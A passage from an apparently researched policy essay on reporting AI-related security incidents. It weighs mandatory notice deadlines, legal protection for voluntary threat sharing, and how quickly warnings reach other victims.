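A company of Brackwater's size could reasonably try In-Q-Tel's containment plan and CISA's sharing checklist before adopting the rest.

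### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Some companies won't report unless they have to. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked, while Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion within days. A legal duty to report would mainly affect the slow companies, which is a good argument for having one.

But reporting an incident to a regulator is different from warning others. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as formal notification to a government body, and information sharing as an exchange among several parties that aims at prevention. An engineer at Brackwater could send a hunch to a counterpart at another company in five minutes, but an official report of the same hunch would probably have to go through the legal department first.

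Legal protection matters for both required reports and voluntary sharing. Under the proposed US rule, nobody could obtain a company's report through a freedom of information request or use it as evidence in an enforcement action, though the facts of the incident wouldn't be protected. Voluntary sharing relies on a 2015 law. Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* explains that this law may cover information about AI if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. A description of injected text that gets past a security control plausibly qualifies, but a company's lawyers may want to check, which takes time. The law was due to expire in December 2026, and *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it.

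Healey argues that governments should decide what a report is for before they set its deadline and contents. The reporting fields proposed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reproduced in *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*, show why. They cover the type of event (including near-misses), the harm, the AI system, the people affected and the response. A regulator could use them to count incidents and compare harms, but they would be much less useful to a security team that needs to know which permission the attacker abused.

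Reporting deadlines designed for oversight can also be too long to warn other victims in time. In the ARTEX campaign that CrowdStrike described, even if the first victim had noticed the attack at once, a report after 24 hours would have come too late for about 18 organisations. A report after 72 hours would have come too late for about 55, and after 15 days the campaign was over. India's six-hour limit, which Healey calls especially onerous, would have been fast enough, but a company rarely understands an attack that soon.

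The best compromise is probably a very short mandatory notice within 24 hours, giving the affected service, any fixed details and a contact, followed by voluntary sharing of technical information. The agency that receives the notice would also need a deadline for passing on the warning, because the notice doesn't protect other potential victims while the agency holds it.

Agencies could make it fairly easy to find out which approach brings faster warnings by publishing, for each incident, when the victim noticed the attack, when the victim reported it, when the agency or an industry group sent a warning, and when the recipients finished searching. They would also need to record how many recipients found the attack before it harmed them, because a fast warning can still be useless.

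Once CIRCIA takes effect, companies just above its size limit in many industries will have to report, while similar companies just below it won't. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups report and how much usable detail they include. To judge whether the rule reduces attacks, they would have to compare whole industries or countries before and after reporting became mandatory, and allow for changes in the attacks over the same period. Comparing attack rates between the two groups wouldn't work, because a warning based on one company's report may protect both.
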